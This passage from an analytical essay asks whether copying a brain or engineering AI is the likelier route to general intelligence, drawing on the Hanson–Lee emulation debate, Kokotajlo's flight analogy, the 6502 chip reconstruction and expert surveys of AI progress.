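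According to Stanford HAI, experiments on animal conditioning inspired this method. The method later helped to explain puzzling measurements from the brain. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from monkey neurons that release the chemical dopamine. These neurons first responded to unexpected juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal meant juice was coming, the neurons responded to the signal instead, and their firing dropped if the juice didn't come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine carries a prediction error much like δ.

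Game-playing programs had already improved by predicting the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind and Harvard found signs that dopamine neurons in mice do the same.

The original idea here was borrowed from psychology, because the conditioning experiments measured what animals did and didn't require knowing how their neurons were connected.

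### Where engineers went their own way

Backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all modern networks, has no clear counterpart in the brain. It works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to that error.

Suppose an input of 1 passes through a connection of strength 0.5 and then one of strength 2. The output is 1, but it should have been 0.6, so it is 0.4 too high. The second connection doubles the effect of any change to the first, so backpropagation corrects the first strength in proportion to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The second connection receives a signal of 0.5, so its correction is proportional to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Calculating the first correction therefore requires knowing the strength of the second connection. A computer can look that up, but a synapse has no known way to read the strength of another synapse further along the path. Stanford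 HAI says that each synapse has to use information physically available to it, and that nobody knows how the brain assigns credit and blame under that restriction.

An artificial connection is also much simpler than a synapse, because its strength is a single number. A synapse in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming memories, contains a network of chemical reactions among hundreds of kinds of molecules.

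Brains learn while they work. Developers train most artificial networks first, then fix their weights before putting the networks to use. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained about this in an October 2025 interview that the software developer Simon Willison quotes: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." A language model can use a new fact while the fact remains in the prompt, but the model's weights don't change.

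Networks also need far more examples than people do. Stanford HAI cites a speech recogniser that learned from 11,940 hours of transcribed speech, which would take a person 16 years to hear at two hours a day. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing predecessor of AlphaZero, played 4.9 million games against itself. To match that, a person would have to play about 450 games a day for 30 years.

It is harder to say how much the Transformer took from the brain. Stanford HAI says the human attentional system inspired attention in neural networks, as the name suggests. But a Transformer's attention compares lists of numbers and can cover thousands of tokens at once, which human attention cannot. Its designers were working on translation, and one of their main aims was a network that would train quickly on parallel chips. Olin-Ammentorp says that many recent advances came from mathematics and from trying things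 out, without explicit guidance from biology.

Engineers took the weighted sum and a few ideas about layers and rewards from the brain, but mostly left out the kind of information a scan would supply, such as the wiring diagram, the cell types and the chemistry. We can infer very little from their success about whether a copy of the brain that included this detail would work, because building a speech recogniser didn't require testing one.

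The useful ideas so far have come from simple experiments, such as the work with a few electrodes in a cat's brain that led to convolution. A complete connectome might lead to a great deal more, but more data doesn't guarantee more principles. Forecasts that AI would need a lot more help from biology also have a mixed record. In 2018 Stanford HAI thought that training networks from random weights was probably an infeasible path to more general, human-like intelligence. Developers have since trained large language models from random weights, and these models can do many more kinds of task than anything available in 2018. Olin-Ammentorp still expects biology to help with problems such as learning on the job in unpredictable surroundings, but engineers could borrow the ideas he proposes without scanning a brain.

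### Birds, beavers and moles

Tyler's case against scanning relies more on the history of engineering than on the history of AI. Besides citing birds, kidneys and beaver dams, Tyler points out that solar panels aren't much like leaves, people don't tunnel much like moles, and submarines don't closely resemble fish.

Tyler's list is persuasive but hard to weigh, because he chose the examples himself. Without a fuller list of the natural things people have tried to reproduce, we can't tell how often other methods beat copying. In most of his cases copying wasn't possible. Nobody in 1903 could have manufactured a bird, for example. This doesn't weaken his argument much, since his point is that engineers usually find a design before anyone can make a copy.

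The aeroplane is also a poor example of a machine designed without ideas from nature. Otto Lilienthal studied storks before he built his gliders. The Wright brothers watched birds twist their wings to keep their balance, and steered their aircraft by twisting its wings, but they left out the feathers and the flapping. The aeroplane therefore belongs in the same row of the table as artificial neural networks, and the comparison supports Tyler both in accepting clues from biology and in rejecting scanning.

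In the online exchange after his essay, Tyler explained why he expected intelligence to follow the same path as flight. Flight depends on abstract principles such as lift, which have nothing to do with bones and feathers. He thought one of the equivalent principles for intelligence was compression, which means storing data in less space by exploiting its patterns. A program that compresses a stream of data well must be good at predicting what comes next, and an agent that can predict the results of its actions can choose better ones.

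A critic objected that perfect compression is uncomputable. Tyler replied that a program could search through all the short programs that might have produced the data, skipping any that ran for more than an hour. The critic calculated that there are about 34 million programs of up to 24 bits, and that if one in ten ran for the full hour, the search would take almost 400 years. The critic argued that a practical compressor needs advance information about which patterns are worth looking for.

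Tyler's suggestion looks good in hindsight. If a language model gives the actual next token a probability of p, a compressor can use that prediction to store the token in about −log₂ p bits, which is about 0.74 bits when p is 0.6 and 0.15 bits when p is 0.9. So training a better predictor of text is the same as training a better compressor, and people discovered this without scanning a brain. But the critic was right that the principle wasn't enough. Developers also needed an efficient network and an enormous amount of data, which came from people.

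### Does human text replace a human brain?

The same critic had a better objection to the comparison with flight. People wanted to get into the air and didn't care whether they did it like a bird, so birds offered a solution to the problem but didn't define it. But much of what we call intelligence is unspoken knowledge about a particular environment, including the people in it. A robot butler must know what words mean in a given social setting, and it can't learn that just by being good at finding causes in raw data. A human brain already contains this knowledge, so it is a much better guide to intelligence than a bird is to flight.

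Tyler answered that natural selection shaped wings for about as long as it shaped brains, and that he saw no obvious difference between them. He preferred to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which needn't involve humans. He said a sufficiently general agent could pick up the local customs quickly. The critic said he wanted a machine that does well in the environments people care about, which are a tiny fraction of all possible environments.

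Language models have largely settled the practical side of this dispute. They capture what words mean in social settings because they learned from a vast amount of text that shows people using words in those settings. The critic was right that a useful machine needs knowledge specific to people, but brain scans aren't the only source. Other methods can supply some of the knowledge that people don't write down. The critic gave walking as an example of a skill that almost nobody can explain, and engineers now train robots to walk by trial and error in simulation.

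Text leaves out some of what is in a brain, such as the diarist's unwritten memories, so anyone who wants to recreate a particular person still needs something like a scan. This matters much less for general AI, which doesn't need any particular person's memories.

Training on text does weaken the comparison with flight, though. Developers design a language model's network and then train it to imitate what people have written, so the result is partly engineered and partly copied from the brain's products, but not from its mechanism. The Wright brothers didn't train their aeroplane on recordings of birds. In a post that MarketNews reprints, Karpathy calls such models "imperfect replicas" and a statistical distillation of humanity's documents. He thinks of them as ghosts rather than animals. He says further training might make them more like animals, or they might stay permanently different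 and still change the world, as planes did without becoming birds.

Whether planes are better than birds also depends on the job. Olin-Ammentorp notes that critics mock brain-inspired engineering as "gluing feathers to the wings of an airplane". He agrees that no bird can carry hundreds of people across the Pacific, but until drones, no aircraft could replace the carrier pigeon, which had delivered small messages for centuries. Alexey Guzey jokes about the same fact in a satire whose narrator dismisses all aircraft as hopelessly specialised and says birds are still the only "general flight" machines.

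### Kokotajlo's graph

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo uses flight for a different purpose. He argues against the view that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly, must be far away because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient.

He imagines two characters arguing about flying machines in the late 1800s. Shorty says the key variable is an engine's power relative to its weight, and that once engines match bird muscle, somebody will work out the details within a few years. Longs replies that nobody understands how birds soar or keep their balance, and that evolution took an immense time to produce birds. In the modern version, Shorty's key variables are the size of a neural network and how long it trains. Shorty expects human-level AI soon after developers can train a network as big as a human brain for the equivalent of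 a human lifetime.

Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight was the key variable for flight before he had any data. He then hired a research assistant to collect figures for historical engines. On the resulting graph, engines' power-to-weight improves steadily, and powered flight arrives at about the time it matches that of bird muscle. He concludes that the Wright brothers' insight and experiments helped determine who flew first, but that progress in engines determined the decade in which it happened.

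He also explains why the brain's complexity is poor evidence about AI. Suppose a simple network ten times the size of a human brain would be enough for transformative AI. Evolution would still have produced the brain we have. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make childbirth harder, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances. Natural selection would therefore have favored complicated designs that needed less space and experience, whether or not a simpler and more wasteful design would have worked. So anyone who thinks AI must wait for some property of the brain has to show that AI needs the property, and that engineers won't find a way to get it soon after they have enough computing power.

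Kokotajlo thinks somebody could make a decent case of this kind about learning from few examples, though he isn't convinced by it. Energy efficiency looks like a weaker candidate, since planes work despite using energy much less efficiently than birds. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that when a current chip serves many users at once, a language model running on it uses less energy per word than a human brain, which uses about six joules for each word a person speaks.

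The essay doesn't discuss emulation, and it mentions mimicking the brain only once, as something that might be necessary if Longs is right. But Kokotajlo's reasoning implies that the brain's complexity is a bigger problem for emulation than for engineered AI. An engineer can leave out any property of the brain that turns out to be unnecessary, while someone copying a brain usually can't, because they don't know which properties are safe to leave out. This gives Tyler a better reason to expect engineered AI first than his list of dams and submarines does, though it doesn't establish how long either will take.

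Kokotajlo himself calls the precedent of flight weak evidence, with good reason. He chose the key variable before he saw the data, but he did so more than a century after the Wright brothers flew. One reader suggested nuclear fusion as a counterexample. For decades, fusion machines have reached temperatures higher than the Sun's core, but controlling the fuel has proved very difficult. Another reader pointed out that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once, which may mean that intelligence is harder. Kokotajlo wanted someone to check whether flight was typical by investigating other attempts to build something with an obvious counterpart in nature.

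### When copying worked

Tyler himself makes exceptions for pictures, films and sound. We copy a face or a voice because we want that particular one, and because cameras and microphones make it easy. These are good precedents for copying a particular person, but poor ones for building a machine that only has to do intellectual work.

Medicine has better examples, such as insulin. In 1978 scientists in California put synthetic genes for human insulin into bacteria, which then produced the hormone, and American regulators approved it for patients in 1982. The scientists copied all 51 amino acids of the human molecule exactly because the body already responded to it. Chemists later altered the design, and by 1996 patients could buy a faster-acting version with two amino acids swapped. Advocates of emulation hope for the same order, with copying first and engineering afterwards. But insulin is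 tiny compared with a brain, and its makers could read its whole structure.

The closest precedent for brain emulation is probably the copying of a bacterium's genome. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute took the DNA sequence of *Mycoplasma mycoides* from a computer file, made a few changes, and built the whole genome of about 1.1 million letters from chemicals. They put it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided as *M. mycoides*. They did this without understanding everything they had copied. When the institute cut the genome down to 473 genes in 2016, its scientists still couldn't say what 149 of them did. But the copying had to be very accurate, since a single missing letter in one essential gene had delayed the 2010 project for weeks.

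This shows that people can copy a complicated living system from a scan and start it up without fully understanding it. But the researchers had a living cell that could already read DNA. No machine can run a connectome the way a cell runs a genome, so people copying a brain would have to build one.

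## Can a brain be copied without being understood?

Tyler's critic used the abacus and Stonehenge to argue that the simpler of two things isn't always built first. By the same reasoning, a copied brain could arrive before engineered AI, but only if people can copy a brain without first understanding it. If they had to understand it first, scanning wouldn't save them the work of design.

### Hanson's case for copying

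Robin Hanson compares copying a brain to running old software on a new computer. When Apple moved the Macintosh to a new kind of processor in 1994, for example, its engineers wrote an emulator that imitated the old one. They had to know what each of the old processor's instructions did, but they didn't have to know how a spreadsheet or a game worked for the emulator to run it. In Hanson's comparison, the brain's cells are the old processor, and the pattern of connections between them is the software.

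Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) say in *Whole Brain Emulation* that people copying a brain need a database of its small parts and their connections, and the "local update rules" that determine how each part changes from one moment to the next. They would not need to know why a piece of cortex has its particular arrangement.

A ring of three neurons shows how a brain could be copied without being understood. Neuron A connects to B, B to C, and C back to A, and each neuron fires one step after the neuron before it. If A fires first, each neuron ends up firing on every third step. The rule for when a neuron fires doesn't include this three-step rhythm, but anyone who copies the rule and the wiring will reproduce it, whether or not they understand it. They do need to copy each neuron correctly, because if they give C a delay of two steps, the rhythm will take four steps instead.

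Copying a brain would take some understanding of it, and Sandberg and Bostrom don't claim otherwise. Modellers need some theory to tell which data matter, and to test the result, they need to know roughly what a brain does.

Hanson also argues that the alternative, understanding the brain well enough to write equivalent software, is harder than it looks. In *How Good 99% Brains?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he distinguishes between the amount of code in a program and the resources it uses. Suppose a video game has 100,000 lines of code, and the 1,000 lines that draw the picture use 99 per cent of the processor's time. A programmer who understood only those lines would understand nearly everything the processor does, but only 1 per cent of the program. Hanson thinks the volume of a brain region is like processor time, partly because activity is fairly even across the brain. The regions that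 are easiest to understand probably contain the least "code", so a scientist might understand 99 per cent of the brain's volume and still be very far from building anything as capable.

Evenly distributed activity is some evidence that volume measures resources, but it doesn't show that the rest of the brain contains a great deal of code. Hanson infers that from the size of ordinary software. He acknowledges that his opponents expect a short, powerful theory of intelligence instead, and replies that "content matters more than architecture."

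Large language models suggest that Hanson was right about content but missed another way to get it. The program that defines and trains such a model can be quite short, while the trained model contains an enormous amount of content that nobody wrote and nobody fully understands. One of Hanson's readers predicted something like this in a reply to the post, arguing that a learning program fed on raw data would produce general AI sooner than emulation would. Hanson's argument is strong against programmers who hope to write a mind by hand, but much weaker against training. (His estimate of how slowly AI research was progressing is a separate argument.)

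In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson bets that a brain cell is easier to model than a whole brain. He points out that in the parts of the brain people have emulated, such as the first stages of sight and hearing, each cell's contribution seems simple. A reader on Overcoming Bias who had worked in a lab that simulated neural networks replied that the lab had found the opposite, because a network of crude neurons was much simpler than one realistic neuron. But a network of crude neurons isn't a model of any particular brain. The reader's experience shows that people can build interesting networks without much biology, which supports the case for engineered AI more than it weakens Hanson's bet.

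### Lee's missing specification

The technology writer Timothy Lee disputed the comparison with emulators in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011). He argued that people can emulate a computer only because other people designed it and specified which details matter. An emulator has to add two numbers whenever the original chip would, but it can ignore the chip's temperature. A brain has no specification, so modellers have to guess which details to keep. Lee expected their small mistakes to grow, as small errors do in a long-range weather forecast.

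Several of Lee's readers thought the weather was a poor comparison. A forecaster has to predict what the atmosphere will do next week, but a climate model only has to produce realistic storms and seasons, which it can do for simulated decades. Similarly, a useful emulation needs to behave like a person but needn't predict what the original would have done on a given day. Sandberg and Bostrom set much the same standard. They note that even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow large, so they allow an emulation to diverge from the original as long as it does something the original might have done.

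Errors in a simulation also don't always grow. An error of 0.001 that doubles at every step exceeds 1 after ten steps, but one that halves at every step shrinks to about a millionth. Engineers simulate aircraft and bridges successfully even though their computers constantly round off numbers. Lee gave no evidence that errors in a brain model would mostly grow, and his readers couldn't show that they would mostly shrink.

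Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that brains do have something like a designer. Natural selection shaped them to process signals, and a signal processor has to keep its signals separate from most of its other physical details. Engineers, for example, make a chip's signals insensitive to small changes in temperature so that it gives the same answers on warm days. Hanson expects evolution to have done something similar in brains. The weather, by contrast, has no function, so nothing has kept its important features separate from the rest. If he is right, modellers can ignore nearly everything in a brain except the signals and how each part turns inputs into outputs.

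Hanson's evidence was that 200,000 people were already using artificial ears, which don't simulate the ear's physics. He added that people can be hit on the head, or take a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with their neurotransmitters, and still do most of what their jobs require. He is mainly interested in emulations as workers, so for him the equivalent of a mildly drugged brain would be good enough.

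Lee answered in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* that nobody made an artificial ear by scanning a natural one. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electricity, and they built a device that did the ear's job differently. He also thought Hanson had changed his position, because finding the brain's signals and working out what each part does to them is a way of understanding the brain. Hanson replied that modellers need only a decent model of how each type of cell processes signals.

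Lee was right about ears, which support Tyler's argument more than Hanson's. But Hanson's last reply is fair. Someone could know how every type of neuron responds to its inputs and still have no idea how people understand a joke.

The evidence from drugs is weaker than it looks, because a drugged brain is still alive and its cells can adjust to the disturbance. A model with the wrong equations may also get that adjustment wrong. Even if most details don't matter, a modeller still has to find out which ones do. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that biology is much less strictly modular than engineering, and that one part often has several jobs. Calcium entering a neuron, for example, can trigger the release of neurotransmitter, help to change the strength of a synapse and switch on genes, so a modeller can't easily classify it as either "signal" or "housekeeping".

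Lee also objected that even with a perfect scan, simulating 100 billion neurons might be as hopeless as predicting how proteins fold. Biologists knew what proteins are made of and how their parts interact, he said, but they still couldn't calculate how an arbitrary protein would fold, and computers were unlikely to manage it within our lifetimes. The general problem is believed to be NP-hard, which roughly means that the hardest cases quickly become too large for any computer.

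Ten years later, John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind published AlphaFold, which predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. So Lee's forecast was much too pessimistic. But AlphaFold is an artificial neural network that learned from known proteins and doesn't simulate how a protein folds, so its success supports engineered AI more than detailed simulation.

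The comparison with folding is also misleading. Finding a protein's most stable shape may require a program to search an astronomical number of possibilities, while running a brain model only requires it to work out each step from the one before. Doubling the number of synapses roughly doubles the work. The total may still be too much computation to be practical, but it doesn't grow as fast as Lee feared.

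### Does a brain have separate software?

Tyler objected to Hanson's comparison, arguing that the emulator would be the complicated part. One of his reasons was that the brain's large-scale structure mostly organises itself as its small parts interact with each other and the environment.

Tyler is not obviously right on the numbers. A human brain has hundreds or perhaps thousands of types of neuron, but at least 100 trillion synapses. Even if each type needed a long and difficult set of equations, the equations for all the types would be far shorter than a list of the synapses. The emulator could then be much simpler than what it runs, as Hanson's comparison requires. That would no longer hold if the equations had to include so much chemistry that each neuron needed its own research project.

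Self-organisation would be a serious obstacle to growing a brain from its genes in simulation, because the modeller would have to reproduce years of development. People scanning an adult brain get the finished structure, so they don't need to know how it formed. They still need the rules for plasticity, and there is little data on those.

Tyler is right that a brain has no clean boundary between program and machine. When a person learns a phone number, some synapses change, and those synapses are also part of the machinery that will process the next one. This is a good reason not to expect anyone to extract a mind and install it on a different brain. But it doesn't prevent copying, because a good enough scan would capture the program and the machine together.

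The essay in The New Atlantis asks for more. Its occasion was a simulation that IBM researchers had presented as being on the scale of a cat's brain. The essayist argues that nobody can emulate a mind without answering four questions:

1. What program does the mind run?
2. In which instruction set is the program written?
3. Which structure in the brain carries out the instructions?
4. Which physical properties of the brain can a simulation leave out?

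A brain can be emulated without anyone knowing the mind's program, and the essayist concedes that even a completely accurate model of a brain might not explain the mind. But anyone building an emulation must still decide what to leave out, and the essayist uses this point well against IBM. Its researchers treated the neuron as the basic unit and left out almost everything smaller, without justifying that choice. The essayist says that with an even cruder model of the neuron, they could have simulated more neurons on the same computer and announced an "ape-scale" or "human-scale" brain, which would have meant just as little.

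A physicist who replied to the essay asked whether a jet engine is a Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer), and whether a computer can simulate one anyway. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a brain must be a computer before a computer can simulate it. His other argument, that neurons are so noisy that exact biological detail can't matter, is less convincing. As the essayist says, small errors might disappear into the noise or add up to wild differences in behaviour, and nobody knows which low-level details are the noise.

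### How much detail is enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom treat this as the central scientific question about emulation. They hope that the brain has "scale separation", meaning that large-scale events don't depend on the exact details of much smaller ones. A computer has scale separation because its logic depends on whether a voltage counts as a 1 or a 0, not on the path of each electron, so a program can emulate the logic without simulating the electrons. In a turbulent fluid, however, small eddies affect large ones, so a simulation that leaves out the small ones goes wrong.

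The roadmap sets out eleven levels of detail, each of which adds to the one before. These are some of them:

| Level | What the model adds |
|---|---|
| 3 | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | The firing of individual neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
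| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

Coarse models need far less data and computing power than fine ones, but they require more understanding, because the modeller has to know what a whole group of neurons does in order to replace it with something simpler. A Lifeboat Foundation (2013) article makes the same point against emulation, arguing that people who don't understand something have to copy more of its detail. Ignorance therefore doesn't rule out copying a brain, but it increases the data and computing power needed.

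At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants which level of detail an emulation would need. Most said levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need to include the structure and location of protein complexes (levels 8 and 9). The consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would require scanning at a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. This was an informal poll of people attending a workshop on brain emulation, so although it is a reasonable guide to their plans, it is weak evidence about what would work.

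The right level of detail depends on facts about brains, so argument alone can't determine it. In some experiments, stimulating a single neuron has influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed, so small events can have large effects. But brains also work reliably despite a lot of random variation. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model might be good enough if its errors are smaller than that variation.

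That standard should distinguish random errors from consistent ones, because only random errors tend to average out. If 10,000 synapses are each randomly up to 1 per cent too strong or too weak, their combined input will be almost exactly right. If all of them are 1 per cent too strong, their combined input will be too, and a neuron close to its threshold may fire when it shouldn't.

Researchers can test whether a model needs some detail, such as the individual ion channels, by modelling the same piece of tissue with and without it and comparing both models with recordings not used to build them. If the detail doesn't improve the predictions, they can probably leave it out. But a ten-minute test might miss a detail that matters only for learning over several months. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if every level of detail turned out to depend on the one below,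 though people could still build useful models of parts of the brain.

### A processor copied from photographs

People have already copied one complicated information processor, the MOS 6502 chip, without relying on its designers' account of how it works. The 6502 was the processor in the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's game console. *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010) describes the method. The team photographed the chip's surface through a microscope, stripped it down to the silicon and photographed it again. They then traced the shapes in each layer and used simple rules about where the layers overlap to work out where the transistors were and how the wires connected them. They made only eight errors among more than 20,000 components, and corrected those errors as they went.

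The resulting simulation could run old Atari games. In the LessWrong discussion *6502 simulated mind uploading for microprocessors*, a contributor who appears to have worked on the project says that other people had written 6502 emulators by learning how the processor works, but the team "only had to understand how transistors work". Even their model of a transistor was imprecise, though it was good enough.

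Another contributor correctly pointed out that the scan came very late and that hardly anyone uses computers copied this way. The 6502 went on sale in 1975, and programmers had little reason to photograph it because they could read its manual. The reply was that people have to scan the thing they want to duplicate when they don't understand it. Nobody has a manual for the brain, so the late arrival of the copied chip is only weak evidence that a copied brain would be late too.

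Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience by analysing the copied chip as if it were a brain. They had the complete wiring of its 3,510 transistors and could record every one as the chip started up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing transistors one at a time from a simulated chip running three video games, much as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, because they do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that only that game happened to need. A careless researcher might conclude that one of these transistors was specialized for *Donkey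 Kong*.

Other methods were also misleading. Some transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none of the examples that Jonas and Kording showed had any direct role in setting it. Regions of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves but were only by-products of its activity. A statistical summary of all the transistors did pick out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. But no method came close to the explanation computer science students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

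The two projects together show that a system can be copied without being understood. The team had a working copy, but Jonas and Kording still couldn't use the usual tools to explain how it worked. This supports Hanson's claim that copying doesn't have to wait for an explanation. It also counts against a plan to build AI by first working out how the brain produces intelligence, but few developers of engineered AI depend on such a plan.

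However, the chip doesn't resolve Lee's doubt that brains have a clean separation between signals and physics. Its designers built in that separation by using switches that are meant to be either on or off. The chip also had only one physical type of transistor, and the team knew what a transistor does before they started.

That knowledge is what people copying a brain lack:

| Step | Processor | Brain |
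|---|---|---|
| Take the images | Photographs through a microscope | Electron microscope images of thin sections |
| Trace the parts | Outlines of each layer | Software tracing, then proofreading |
| Find the connections | Rules about overlapping layers | Identifying synapses |
| Work out what each part does | Known in advance | No general method |

A neuron is arguably the brain's closest equivalent to a transistor, as Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests, and biophysicists understand in general how a neuron fires. But a neuron may have thousands of inputs and responds partly at random, while a transistor on the 6502 processor has three terminals and does the same thing every time. The human brain also has hundreds of types of neuron. Jonas and Kording wrote that no technique could recover each neuron's input-output function along with the wiring.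 Software can now infer some of the chemistry from images, such as which neurotransmitter a fruit fly's neuron probably releases, but it can't infer the whole function.

Hanson argues that scientists already have good models of some types of cell and just need to make them for the others. Having models of every type would help a great deal, but it might not be enough to copy a particular brain. Two neurons of the same type can have different numbers of ion channels and respond differently to the same input, so modellers would also need a way to tell from the scan how each neuron differs from the standard model.

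## Did success at separate tasks show progress towards general intelligence?

Even if people can copy a brain without understanding it, the copy will be the first general AI only if engineers haven't already built one by other methods. The argument from practical engineering depends on the assumption that they have made good progress towards this, because success at separate tasks leads to general AI. In about 2010 there was little evidence that it did. Engineered AI has since become much more general, but not mainly by building on success at separate tasks.

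### The evidence in about 2010

Deep Blue played chess and Watson answered quiz questions, but neither could do the other's task. The people who built such systems could switch tasks, as Brown and Mercer did when they left speech recognition for trading, but the programs couldn't. Experts had fitted each program to its task by hand, so a team that finished a chess machine was hardly any closer to building a quiz machine.

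The tasks computers did well also seemed to be poor evidence of general intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He suggested that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that people aren't very good at it. If so, Deep Blue's victory mostly showed that chess is less difficult than it seems to people.

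In an online discussion from about this time, a supporter of emulation listed things that engineers still couldn't build, including a robot that walked reliably, a face recogniser as good as a person, and an arm that could pick up any ordinary object. Somebody replied that the problems with walking and lifting were partly due to robots' bodies, which had fewer ways to move and a much poorer sense of touch than human bodies. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why machines were also worse than people at recognising faces.

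Translation looked more promising. A critic in Tyler's online exchange called Google's progress "evidence certainly, but not strong" that machines were on the way to understanding language. The best translation programs of the time relied on statistics and were beating those that tried to use grammar, so translation could improve a great deal without much understanding.

A sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" shows the limits of that approach. A translator working into French has to write "il" if "it" is the trophy and "elle" if it is the suitcase. If "big" becomes "small", the right pronoun changes. People find this easy because they know how containers work, but counts of neighbouring words don't help much.

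Evidence for a claim is weaker the more likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose somebody gives a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that engineered AI is on a direct path to general AI. They think a good statistical translator has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if that is true and a 60 per cent chance if it isn't. When the translator appears, they should multiply the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the chance only to 27 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how the critic could be impressed by the translator and still doubt that general AI was near.

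### What Watson needed

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, found Watson more encouraging. Soon after its win in February 2011, he asked on his blog whether anyone could have built it in 2000. If not, he reasoned, machines had struggled with language because they lacked processing power and memory, not because nobody understood how the brain is organised. This is a good argument against the need for scanning, since a connectome doesn't make computers faster.

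One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that Watson's hardware could reportedly do 80 trillion calculations a second, while the fastest supercomputer of November 2000 managed 4.9 trillion. Another thought that Wikipedia had made more difference, and a third said that books had described the statistical methods by 2000. The readers didn't settle which of these had been missing, but none of the three involves brain scanning.

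Watson's winning score exaggerated its advantage at answering questions, because it could press the buzzer very quickly. Aaronson reported that people at MIT doubted whether IBM had built a general question-answering system rather than a machine for playing *Jeopardy!*.

Aaronson didn't think general AI was close. Watson led him to cut his guess for the arrival of the singularity, when AI would transform the world, from about 5,000 years to about 4,000, though he joked that he had made up both numbers. He noted that *Jeopardy!* was a less formal problem than chess, and wondered whether it would take 100 or 1,000 more steps as large as the one from chess to *Jeopardy!* to reach a machine that could pass for a person in conversation.

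Nobody knew how to measure how far success at a separate task advanced progress towards general intelligence. One reader suggested that the next great challenge should be to build a machine that could teach itself to play chess like a grandmaster, starting from the rules and a few basic principles. AlphaZero did this six years later, starting from only the rules, but it was still a narrow system.

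### Hanson's survey

Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, tried to measure how far AI was from human-level ability by asking experts how much progress they had made towards it. In *AI Progress Estimate*, which he began in 2012, he guessed that research on probability in AI had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way in 20 years, without noticeably speeding up. A few other veterans at a conference he attended roughly agreed.

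Over the next five years, he put the question to other researchers he met. He asked about each subfield as people had defined it 20 years earlier, so that nobody could simply redefine it around whatever had gone well. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) collects the answers, which include these:

| Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
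| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | Not given |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% | Faster |
| Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster |
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level before the 20 years began | Not given |

Faltings's answer illustrates the gap between narrow and general ability. Constraint satisfaction means finding an arrangement that obeys a set of rules, such as a school timetable with no clashes. Programs had been better than people at this for 20 years, but that hadn't made them good at language. Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, told Hanson that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years, but deeper question answering still had far to go.

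In Hanson's extrapolation, a subfield that covers 5 per cent of the distance in 20 years would take 20/0.05 = 400 years to cover all of it, leaving 380 years to go. At 10 per cent, 180 years would remain. Hanson concluded that general AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. He later used this estimate to argue that emulation would come first, which made the slow progress of engineered AI part of the case for scanning.

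Hanson's sample was very small, at about 15 people. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same method to a larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Hanson's answers give a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI, while the 107 usable answers from the larger survey give a median of 36 years.

Experience explains some of this difference. Hanson asked only people who had spent at least 20 years in their subfield. The larger survey included eight such people, whose answers give a median of 142 years, compared with 24 years for the 69 people with less than ten years' experience. Newcomers may overrate recent progress, as AI Impacts acknowledges. But if most of the progress had come recently, veterans' answers would also imply a longer wait, because they average the recent progress with the slower years before it. In the larger survey, 67 per cent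 of the researchers said progress was speeding up.

Acceleration greatly shortens the extrapolated wait. Suppose a subfield has covered 5 per cent of the distance in 20 years. At a constant pace, it would need another 380 years to finish. If its pace has been doubling every five years and continues to do so, it will cover another 80 per cent in the next 20 years and finish about a year later.

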